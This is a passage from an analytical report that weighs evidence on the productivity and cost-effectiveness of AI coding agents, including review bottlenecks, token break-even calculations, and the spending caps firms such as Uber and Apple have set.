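| Pull requests per person | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The figures in the top row rose 21-fold in one project and nearly 18-fold in the other, mostly because the number of contributors grew. Output per person fell slightly in vLLM and rose by a third in SGLang, and Li and colleagues describe it as stable. AI tools may have helped newcomers take part, but both projects also serve an industry that was growing very quickly, and there is no comparison group to separate the two causes.

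The projects also show signs of strain in code review. In vLLM, monthly merges fell from 69% to 54% of the number of pull requests opened, and in SGLang from 70% to 62%. Half of the merged pull requests took about a day or less to merge, but the slowest tenth took more than two weeks. The typical pull request drew about four times as many comments as before, although its size stayed at around 20 added lines in two files.

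Li and colleagues found that automated accounts wrote fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests and concluded that humans drove the growth. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote, because a developer who asks an agent for a change and submits it under their own name counts as human.

### What Faros found, and what it can't show

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has much broader data in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). It covers 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams over the two years to March 2026. The data come from project trackers, code repositories and incident logs, so they don't rely on developers to judge their own speed accurately. Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI tools least with the two when the team used them most.

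| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Large features ("epics") completed per developer | +66% |
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents (failures in live systems) per month | +58% |
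| Incidents per pull request | +243% |
| Lines deleted for each line added | +861% |

Faros concludes that AI has sped up the writing of code that isn't ready for use. The company benefits when managers worry about hidden costs, because it offers customers a closer analysis of their own data. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but several support the conclusion less well than they seem to.

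The quarters with the most AI use would mostly have come later, so anything else that changed over those two years, such as layoffs, new products or pressure to ship, looks like an effect of AI. Faros describes no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed flat. It also left out any measure without a statistically significant correlation with AI use.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent with each other. If incidents per month rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports 16% more per developer. The figures probably come from different sets of companies, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents pull up the average. With 58% more incidents and 16% more pull requests, a team of constant size would have about 36% more incidents per pull request, which is still a serious deterioration but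 far less than the reported 243%.

Bugs per pull request rose by 29%, but the size of pull requests rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same teams, that works out to about 15% fewer bugs per changed line. Faros says it has not yet adjusted for size.

The increase in deleted code is the hardest number to interpret. A team that used to delete 20 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 192 for every 100, so its code base would be shrinking, which can't be typical. Faros offers three possible explanations but can't distinguish between them with its data. Developers may be replacing AI code that turned out badly, clearing out old systems they never had time to fix, or returning sooner to code they were unhappy with. A firm can find out which applies by checking how old the deleted lines were.

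The causes matter because they call for different remedies. Faros advises firms to improve code before it reaches reviewers rather than add more reviewers. But the queue model gives about the same fivefold rise in review time for 16% more pull requests, even if the code is no worse. In that example, raising reviewers' capacity from 24 to 27 pull requests a week would bring the average time back to about 1.3 days. A firm could test this cheaply by giving a few teams more time for review.

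DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, has reported less negative results. Its 2024 report linked more AI use to slightly lower throughput and less stable releases, while its 2025 report linked it to higher throughput but still to instability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. DORA also argued that good engineering practices protect a team from the downsides, but Faros found no such protection. DORA relies on surveys and Faros on records, and neither can establish causation. The link between AI use and instability is the better-supported finding because it appears in both.

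The 66% increase in epics is the best evidence in the report that AI leads to more finished software, since an epic is a whole feature that takes several work cycles. But teams decide what counts as an epic, and they may have begun to split their plans into smaller ones. In the tenth of the data that recorded releases, teams released software about 11% less often.

### Is the code harder to maintain?

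Software keeps costing money after release because other developers have to change it. If AI-assisted code takes longer to change, the time saved writing it could be lost over the following years. Few studies cover that period. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools and found that most dealt with short-term effects and only four covered quality assurance.

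Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested the question directly with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application, about half of them with AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 new developers, who had to extend it without AI and without knowing who had written it.

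The AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend and the other code 173. The difference is not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Scores on an automated measure of code quality were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10. (Borg works for CodeScene, which sells that measure.)

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown in later changes. The experiment had enough participants to detect a large effect reliably, but only about a one in six chance of detecting a small one. At the bad end of the range, each later change would take 22% longer. Suppose AI saves about an hour and a half on a five-hour feature, based on the 31% median saving in the first phase. If every later change then takes 38 minutes longer, the extra time exceeds the saving by the third change.

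The 31% is only a rough guide, because participants who preferred AI got to use it rather than being assigned at random. The study also took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, so developers read most of what went into their solutions. Someone who accepts a thousand lines from an agent without reading them closely may produce very different software. The code base was also small, while the complaints from METR's maintainers were about large, old projects with unwritten rules.

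Borg and colleagues found that developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for other code. This is a possible warning sign, but the developers extending AI-assisted code also simplified such functions more often (20% compared with 9%), so the net effect on quality is unclear.

### Two AI companies, two accounts

The companies that build the models are also among the heaviest users of coding agents, so their experience is an early indication of what other firms might see. However, they have an interest in making that experience look good.

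Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which drew on the company's October securities filing, put the next quarter's figure at over 45 times. If Anthropic calculated both figures in the same way, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months.

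Anthropic's models have improved much less dramatically. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and accepted free tokens but no payment from Anthropic.

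Benchmark scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The two estimates are close, and both are far below 8 and 45.

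Part of the gap has the same explanation as in the formula at the start of this section. Engineers at an AI company write code to run experiments, and the experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computing}^{0.45}$$

Under this equation, doubling the pace of progress with the same chips takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If 45 times as much code were equivalent to 45 times as much labour, progress would be about eight times as fast. Nobody has found a speedup close to that, so most of the extra code can't be worth as much as the code engineers wrote in 2024.

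METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. When he counts that increase separately, AI's share falls below half. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not settle Tadepalli's objection, which is about computing power used for research rather than for training. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

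In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment.

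In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This and the October account could both be true if AI has recently taken over work that once needed more people or chips, because progress could then continue at its old pace with AI responsible for more of it. The lab may also have seen a change in the weeks between. The October account deserves more weight in judging whether AI coding is worthwhile, because it rests on an index the company tracks over time rather than on an interview remark.

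### What to count instead

Lines of code are a poor measure of value because the same result can take few lines or many. In the first phase of the experiment by Borg and colleagues, participants adding the same feature submitted between 18 and 10,788 lines. About 90% of the longest submission was comments, test code and a large styling library. On average, developers with AI added three times as many lines as those without, but the median developer with AI added fewer than the median developer without it.

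Merged pull requests are a somewhat better measure, since a reviewer has to accept each one. But besides the splitting problem in the Copilot trials, a merged pull request may still cause an incident later. Results also vary between studies. Faros found that heavy AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests per developer in its 2025 data and 16% more in its 2026 data. It suspects that the review bottleneck explains the drop, but the two datasets cover different companies.

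Better measures track work until it reaches customers. DORA's four standard ones are how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to go live, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers from one. If a team writes more code but lets it pile up in review, its changes will take longer to go live, and careless use of agents will raise the share that cause a failure. These measures still don't show whether anyone wanted the software. To find that out, a firm has to count how many of its planned features it delivered, how many customers use them and how many it had to rebuild.

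SPACE, a framework that Borg and colleagues use, also considers developers' own experience of the work. It covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Its designers meant firms to combine several of these because no single number captures productivity. Lines of code and pull requests both measure activity, which is the easiest of the five to inflate with a coding agent.

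The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of measure. If a firm gives an agent to half the developers on a team, they may send more code for review to colleagues who don't have one. The developers with the agent then look better partly because the extra reviewing has slowed the others down. Giving the agent to whole teams in random order avoids most of this problem. The firm can then compare how many working hours teams with and without the agent need for each feature that customers keep using, including time spent reviewing code and fixing failures.

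## How large must the gain be for the tokens to pay for themselves?

A coding tool pays for itself when the hours it saves are worth more than the bill and the extra work it causes. Let h be the hours a developer saves in a month, w the value of one of those hours, T the monthly bill, and x the hours the team spends on extra review, rework and training. The tool pays when hw > T + wx, or

$$h > \frac{T}{w} + x$$

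With x at zero for now and w at $120, the low end of the range for a US senior developer, every $2 of tokens has to save a minute of work. The $120 is close to the figure in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026), which puts a senior engineer's loaded cost at $224,000 a year, or $122 an hour over 1,835 hours. At Anthropic's average of $13 a day, the tokens have to save 6.5 minutes a day, and at $200 a day they have to save an hour and 40 minutes.

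| Bill per developer | Monthly total (21 working days) | Hours to save per month | Share of coding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 a day | $273 | 2.3 | 4% |
| $1,500 a month | $1,500 | 12.5 | 24% |
| $200 a day | $4,200 | 35 | 67% |
| $7,500 a month | $7,500 | 62.5 | 120% |

(The last column assumes a 173-hour month, which is 40 hours a week, with 30% of it spent coding. That leaves 52 hours of coding.)

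The bottom row is roughly what Ramp's heaviest spenders pay per employee. Faster coding alone can't recover that cost, because on these assumptions the developer spends only 52 hours coding. For the spending to break even, the agent would have to take over other parts of the job or produce work that nobody would otherwise have done.

In Jellyfish's customer data for May 2026, more than half of users cost under $100 each, which saving 50 minutes of work a month would cover. At the 99th percentile, the bill was $2,452, which would require saving more than 20 hours.

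### What an 18% time saving is worth

METR's open-source maintainers took 18% less time per task with AI in late 2025, which allows 22% more output per hour. In early 2025 they took 19% longer with AI, which means 16% less output per hour.

An 18% saving on 52 hours of coding frees 9.3 hours a month, worth about $1,120. If the developer spends those hours coding with the same tool, they finish extra work that would have taken 11.4 hours by hand, worth about $1,370. Both figures are several times the average bill but less than $1,500. The lower figure is safer for budgeting because few developers spend every freed hour coding.

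The next table starts from the $1,120 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hours gained per month | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None (18% saving, 30% coding, 173 hours, $120) | 9.3 | $1,120 |
| Time saving of 4% (METR's newly recruited developers) | 2.1 | $250 |
| Time saving of 38% (best end of METR's interval) | 19.7 | $2,370 |
| Tasks take 9% longer (worst end of the interval) | −4.7 | −$560 |
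| Coding takes 11% of the month | 3.4 | $410 |
| Agent helps with 60% of the month | 18.7 | $2,240 |
| 153 hours actually worked, after leave | 8.3 | $990 |
| Developer at the 25th percentile of pay ($73 an hour) | 9.3 | $680 |
| Firm puts only half the freed time to use | 4.7 | $560 |

The tool's value depends most on the time saving and the share of the month it applies to, the two numbers firms know least about. A 4% saving on 11% of the month is worth about $90, while a 38% saving on 60% is worth about $4,700. A $250 bill is likely to pay off across most of that range, but a $1,500 bill will pay off only if at least one assumption turns out to be favorable.

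### Costs that never reach the bill

Many firms underestimate T. Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer* uses the example of an invented firm with 40 developers on $39 Copilot seats. After adding charges beyond the included credits, a second tool, a shared API key and subscriptions that staff claimed as expenses, the cost is $146 per developer, which is still only the cost of 73 minutes of a senior developer's time.

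The extra hours, x, can easily cost more than the tokens. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) counts 45 to 90 minutes to write the specification for a medium-sized feature, 4.3 minutes of a senior's time to check each suggestion, and two to four senior hours for each urgent fix. At $120 an hour, checking two suggestions costs about $17, more than the average day's tokens. One urgent fix a month would cost $240 to $480 and use up between a fifth and nearly half of the $1,120. (The 4.3 minutes comes from 2024, when most developers were checking short completions.)

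METR's 18% already accounts for the time developers spend prompting, checking and making repairs after review, so a firm should not subtract that time again. The figure leaves out the reviewer's time and any defects that surface later.

Some evidence on the burden on colleagues comes from a survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of those who answered, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it (*The AI Era's Lines of Code?*). Even if that average covers only the 55%, it comes to nearly four hours a month for each person who answered, or about $460. Subtracting that from the $1,120 leaves $660, which still covers an average bill. Training is a smaller, one-time expense. If a developer spends 20 hours learning to use an agent, that adds $200 a month when spread over a year.

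Bugs that reach customers may be the largest cost. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest mix in each. Escaped bugs cost more than either labour or tokens, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Better agents saved more money than cheaper tokens did, because they made fewer mistakes and needed less supervision. With weak agents, mixed teams were not consistently cheaper than teams of people alone. These results depend on the bug rates and costs Herbold assumed, but they suggest that a firm could lose money by picking the cheapest model.

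### Average and marginal return

The calculation so far covers the whole bill, but a firm setting a budget also needs to know whether additional spending pays for itself. Suppose a developer's time is worth $120 an hour, the first $200 of tokens saves ten hours, and the next $600 saves two more. The whole $800 buys $1,440 of time, an average return of $1.80 per dollar. But the last $600 buys only $240 of time, or 40 cents per dollar, so the firm would be better off stopping at $200.

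Most vendor reports for managers show averages. For example, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot dashboard shows credit use alongside cost per developer, share of payroll and pull requests per month.

Jellyfish has published the most widely quoted data on marginal returns. Its head of research, Nicholas Arcolano, argues against "tokenmaxxing", the practice of treating high token use as a goal in itself, in *How to embrace the spirit of ‘Tokenmaxxing’ without breaking the bank* (2026). The research behind it covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. In Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), the fifth of developers who spent least used about $3 of tokens in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average, while the fifth who spent most used $1,822 and merged 23. Jellyfish calculates that the cost per merged pull request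 rose from $0.28 in the lowest-spending group to $89.32 in the highest.

The extra tokens look like better value when compared with the cost of labour. The heavy spenders merged 12 more pull requests for $1,819 more, or about $152 each, which is the cost of 76 minutes of a senior developer's time. At 52 hours of coding a month, even the top group averaged nearly seven hours per merged pull request. So the extra tokens would pay for themselves if they caused only three of the 12 extra pull requests.

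It is hard to know whether they caused even three, because the heavy users may simply be the people who code most. Jellyfish's figures for Cursor users at 324 companies show how strong this selection effect could be. The second-lightest group of users used 0.7 million more tokens than the lightest and merged nearly eight more pull requests. Those tokens cover at most a few long agent sessions, which are unlikely to have produced eight pull requests. More plausibly, many of the lightest users hardly write code at all. Above that level, extra tokens went with almost no increase in merged pull requests, and one step up in spending even went with a decrease.

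Jellyfish also estimated how much revenue a pull request must bring in for heavy use to maximise a firm's net gain. The threshold was about $69, the cost of 35 minutes of a senior developer's time. Most pull requests are probably worth more than that, but the estimate counts only tokens as a cost, and half an hour of senior review would add $60. Jellyfish separately measured return on investment by dividing the net revenue from all of a developer's pull requests, including those they would have written anyway, by the developer's token cost. By that measure, the return is highest for developers who spend $3 a quarter on tokens.

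### Following the same developers

Comparing developers with themselves removes much of the selection problem. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their weeks without it, holding time in the editor and browser constant.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Pull requests completed, compared with no use |
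|---|---|
| 1–41 | +21% |
| 42–164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

Going from moderate to heavy use added almost nothing to the number of pull requests, partly because heavy use went with more large changes. For pull requests that touched at least seven files, the gains were 11%, 47% and 70% as use increased. Engineers may also use Copilot more in weeks when the work suits it, which could account for some of the gains. General enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely explanation, because use of Microsoft's other Copilot tools, in Word or Teams, did not predict more pull requests. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in the result.

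*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

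Not all of that rise came from AI. He and colleagues used each developer's record before adoption to estimate that by April AI was raising output about 1.46-fold. Over 52 hours of coding, the extra work would have taken 24 hours without AI and is worth about $2,860, more than three times the $856 bill. Their most cautious method gave a gain of about 14%, worth about $880, which barely covers the bill.

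The gain from adopting AI also differed widely by repository age. It was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If developers on the older code spent the average amount on tokens, their gain was worth about $750, less than the tokens cost. Senior engineers gained about as much as others.

He and colleagues also found that the quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while average users gained between 5% and 26% and light users gained nothing. They treat this pattern as descriptive because productive developers use more tokens simply by doing more work, so it may not contradict Jellyfish's flattening curve. The review load per reviewer also doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so some of the saving may be review work that the company stopped doing.

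### What the last dollar buys

The JetBrains data give the best estimate of marginal return because they link each engineer's weekly token use to the code that engineer committed. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. This is equivalent to about 0.13% more commits for every 1% more tokens.

That is enough for a rough spending ceiling. A developer who costs W a month and codes for a share p of it produces code worth about pW. If 1% more tokens raises that output by e percent, the next 1% of spending pays for itself only while T is below

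$$T^* = e \times p \times W$$

With e = 0.13, p = 30% and W = $20,760 (173 hours at $120), the ceiling is about $810 a month. The table shows what one more dollar buys at different levels of spending.

| Monthly spending | Value of the next dollar | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $16.20 | $3.70 to $39.90 |
| $250 | $3.20 | $0.75 to $8.00 |
| $1,500 | $0.54 | $0.12 to $1.33 |
| $7,500 | $0.11 | $0.02 to $0.27 |

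Token spending can rise well above the average bill and still be worthwhile, but at $1,500 an extra dollar probably returns less than a dollar. These estimates are much less certain than they look because they come from five weeks at one company. Engineers there chose how much to spend, so a cap or a spending target might have a different effect. The ceiling on worthwhile spending doubles if agents help with 60% of the job. The formula doesn't work near zero spending, where it implies that a developer without tokens writes no code.

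Still, other data also show output rising much less than spending. By the JetBrains study's calculation, Jellyfish's figures imply that ten times the spending goes with about 40% more output, compared with about 35% for the same engineer at JetBrains. Arcolano told WorkOS, a software company, that very low token use shows a developer is missing out, but that returns diminish as spending rises and waste and review queues start to matter. Attention is another limit, as 84% of active users in Jellyfish's data never ran more than two agents at once.

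Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said in March 2026 that he would be "deeply alarmed" if a $500,000 engineer used less than $250,000 of tokens a year. The formula puts the ceiling on token spending for such an engineer at $20,000 to $30,000 a year, depending on whether the $500,000 includes benefits. The ceiling is no more than about $240,000 even with the top of the JetBrains range and an agent that helps with the whole job. In Herbold's simulations, too, the cheapest teams spent more on developers than on agents unless a project demanded very fast delivery, and no single budget per developer suited every project.

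Beyond the ceiling, the firm may gain more by spending on something else. Jellyfish found that each doubling of the effort developers put into instruction files, which tell an agent about the code and its conventions, was associated with about 29% more merged pull requests. The best developers may also write the best instructions, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### Hours that nobody uses

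All these calculations value a saved hour at what the developer costs, but the firm pays the same salary whether or not the developer saves time, so it gains only if someone puts the hour to use. Nine hours a month is about 27 minutes per working day, and a developer can easily lose that to a longer lunch or a slower afternoon.

The firm saves cash only if the time saved lets it avoid hiring someone. At 9.3 hours a month each, about 19 developers save as much time as one full-time employee works, and that employee would cost $20,760 a month. The 19 developers' bills total $4,750 at the average of $250 each, which is far less than the cost of the hire, but at $1,500 each they total $28,500, and hiring would be cheaper.

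Self-reports make the saving look much larger. Technical staff at JetBrains who rated the company's two main coding agents said the tool had saved them a median of ten hours in the past week. That is 43 hours a month, worth about $5,200, which would justify almost any bill in this section. Yet the company's engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. Some of the difference is work that never becomes a commit, and some is probably optimism, like that of METR's maintainers, who believed they had saved time when they had lost it.

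Developers may also work longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output, but developers give up the added time even if the firm doesn't pay for it.

### Work that nobody would have done

The main argument for spending more than the break-even figure is that agents make new work possible. In 58% of the JetBrains evaluations, respondents said the agent had enabled work in the past month that they would otherwise not have done. Of the 44 who described this work, 36% mentioned unfamiliar code or technology and 25% mentioned tasks they would have put off or handed to someone else. One had tackled a problem that "would otherwise take weeks so we would never have picked it up".

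Suppose a task would take a developer 40 hours by hand, at a cost of $4,800, but only four hours with an agent, at a cost of $540 including $60 of tokens. If the firm had decided the task wasn't worth doing by hand, its value is less than $4,800, and the gain from using the agent is that value minus $540. The gain could be thousands of dollars for a small internal tool that ten people use every day, but a dashboard that nobody opens would lose the firm $540.

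The survey suggests there are plenty of both. When asked what value their week's work with the agent had created, 59% of respondents chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Commit and pull request counts miss most of this work, so they understate what tokens buy, though nobody has measured by how much. Work outside a developer's field may also be worth less than it seems. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes research in which AI helped everyone brainstorm equally well, but people working far from their own skills did 13% worse than experts when they carried out the idea.

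Counting only the hours saved leaves out the value of earlier delivery. If a feature would occupy one developer for ten weeks and then earn $10,000 a month, an 18% saving on the 30% of the time spent coding would shorten the project by about half a week and bring in roughly $1,250 of extra revenue. The hours saved are worth about $2,600, so the earlier revenue adds almost half as much again. For a product that has to beat a competitor or meet a legal deadline, speed could be worth many times more than the hours. In Herbold's simulations, teams with agents reached delivery speeds that no team of people alone could match. But finishing the code half a week sooner is only worth something if that time isn't then lost waiting for review.

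## How do firms limit token spending, and what do the limits cost them?

Until the spring of 2026, several large technology firms worried less about the cost of AI than about staff using it too little. Landymore reported that Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by tokens used and that Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. According to Electrek, some teams at Tesla built dashboards that ranked people the same way, and the company's software engineers often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week. By the summer, all three firms were trying to spend less.

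### What a leaderboard rewards

A developer can use more tokens without producing anything more, and a leaderboard of token use can reward waste because agents reread the conversation with each request. For example, a developer might have two unrelated tasks, each the size of the example session of 100 requests. The model reads 23.8 million tokens in total if the developer starts a new conversation for the second task, and 43.8 million if the old one stays open. On Claude Opus 5.5, keeping the old conversation open raises the bill from $8.86 to $12.77 and moves the developer up the leaderboard for the same work.

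Some people also inflate the count on purpose. According to the Miami Herald, Amazon scrapped its leaderboard after staff gamed it. Meta has dropped its leaderboard too.

The leaderboards had the sensible aim of getting people to try the tools. The first few dollars of tokens probably return many times their cost, so it pays to turn a non-user into a light user. But a ranking mostly motivates the people near the top, whose next dollar of tokens is worth the least. A firm that wanted wider use could have counted how many people used an agent each month, regardless of how much they used it.

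### Uber's budget and its cap

Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and encouraged its use with a leaderboard. The company spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*.

Uber has not published the size of that budget. Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), a Chinese report, put the cost at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month and roughly estimated a total of $24 million over four months, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 each. If that is right, Uber had planned for about $330 per engineer per month and spent three times as much. The total is small next to the $951 million Uber spent on research and development in the first quarter, but it was a problem because nobody had forecast it and Uber had no reason to think the growth would stop.

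Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, also doubted that the company was getting much for its money. He said on a podcast in May that it was very hard to connect the usage figures with something like 25% more useful features for customers, and that the link was "not there yet."

In early June a spokesperson confirmed that Uber had limited every employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The cap covered only agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and spending on one tool did not count toward the limit on another. Employees could track their use on a dashboard and apply to exceed the cap in special cases, according to 江瀚视野's *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (2026).

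Uber's cap on AI coding tools was loose. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, calculated that an engineer who used the full allowance on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package of its US software engineers. At that pay, the tokens would have to save the engineer about 17 hours of work a month to cover their cost. Willison, a heavy user, uses about $1,000 of tokens a month with each of two vendors and would have stayed under the cap.

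By August, Uber had changed its system, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). Each engineer now has one spending tier shared by all the interactive tools, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending, and a manager can approve a move to a higher tier. The shared tier closes a gap in the June rule, which let a developer who had spent $1,500 in Claude Code spend another $1,500 in Cursor. The developer would first have to pay for Cursor to read the same files again.

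Medisetty, an engineer at the company, reported that weekly agent requests rose 9.4-fold between February and August, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, credited engineering work for the stable spending and denied that restricted access was the reason. But the cap was in force for part of that time, so it may have helped keep spending stable.

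The two figures also cover different periods, which makes the achievement look larger than it was. With the model held constant, Uber's cost per 1,000 requests fell 34% from its peak, enough to offset a rise of about 50% in requests. Either a shift to cheaper models offset the rest of the 9.4-fold growth, or much of that growth happened before April, when spending was still rising. The headline of Mills (2026), *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, is true only of unit costs.

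Macdonald's question is still open. By August, agents accounted for more than 70% of Uber's pull requests, but AI Engineer, the website of a conference where Uber presented its work, cautions that such figures alone do not establish quality. Medisetty's strongest evidence on quality is that Uber's code-review agent found known bugs more accurately, and became much cheaper, after a change of model.

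### Apple, Microsoft, Meta and AT&T

In October 2026 Apple lowered the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from $300 to $200, and it plans further cuts that could bring some engineering teams down to $100, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 cap. *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) adds that some teams may get as little as $25 a day and will need approval from senior leaders for more.

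Some Apple employees said few people were using the full $300, so the savings may be small, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026). Lowering the daily cap from $300 to $200 saves money only on days when somebody would have spent more than $200. Apple is also encouraging staff to use cheaper models or AI that runs on their own devices, which could save more because it affects everyone's bill.

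Other firms have set limits at very different levels.

| Firm | Limit | Rough monthly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |
| Apple, many groups outside engineering | $100 a day | $2,100 |
| Uber, from mid-2026 | $1,500 a month per tool | $1,500 per tool |
| Tesla, from July 2026 | $200 a week | $870 |
| Apple, some teams (planned) | $25 a day | $525 |
| Accenture | $29 a month of centrally funded Claude Enterprise | $29 |

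(The daily caps assume 21 working days.)

All of these limits except Accenture's exceed the $150 to $250 a month that Anthropic gives as the average for Claude Code. Tesla's cap does not apply to test versions of products from xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Musk had urged staff to try xAI's model Grok, but many preferred Claude, according to The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week*. The exemption therefore encourages those employees to use a model they had not chosen, and someone still has to pay for its tokens.

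In May, Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, its own product. Tilo reports that Microsoft has cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. The saving is hard to check because it is measured against a projection, and some of the cost may have moved to another part of Microsoft, since Copilot also offers Anthropic's models.

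In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was limiting staff spending on Anthropic's and other AI tools and that AT&T had begun to restrict some employees' access to Copilot, but it gave no amounts for either company. AT&T has since published its savings from a different method, sending work to cheaper models.

### Caps, pools and approvals

Per-person spending caps are most useful for preventing accidents. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes an unnamed company that received a $500 million bill for Claude because its managers had forgotten to set limits. A blog post by the consultancy Convective, *5 Ways Sloppy Code Inflates Your AI Bill*, reports that Amazon lost $1.8 million on an AI task that nobody monitored for five months. Automated jobs need their own limits because per-person caps may not cover them,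 and Uber keeps separate tiers for these jobs.

A cap's effect also depends on whether it applies daily or monthly. A developer who spends $20 on 18 days and $500 on three days uses $1,860 in a month. That is less than half of the $4,200 that a $200 daily cap allows over those 21 days, yet the cap would stop this developer three times, probably on the days with the largest jobs. However, a daily cap stops a runaway agent sooner than a monthly one, so a firm could combine a generous daily limit with a tighter monthly one.

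A team can also share one budget, but then each developer spends money a colleague may need later. If a team of 10 has $5,000 a month and two developers have spent $4,600 by the 10th, the other eight have $50 each for the rest of the month. Shared budgets suit small teams whose lead can see who is spending and why.

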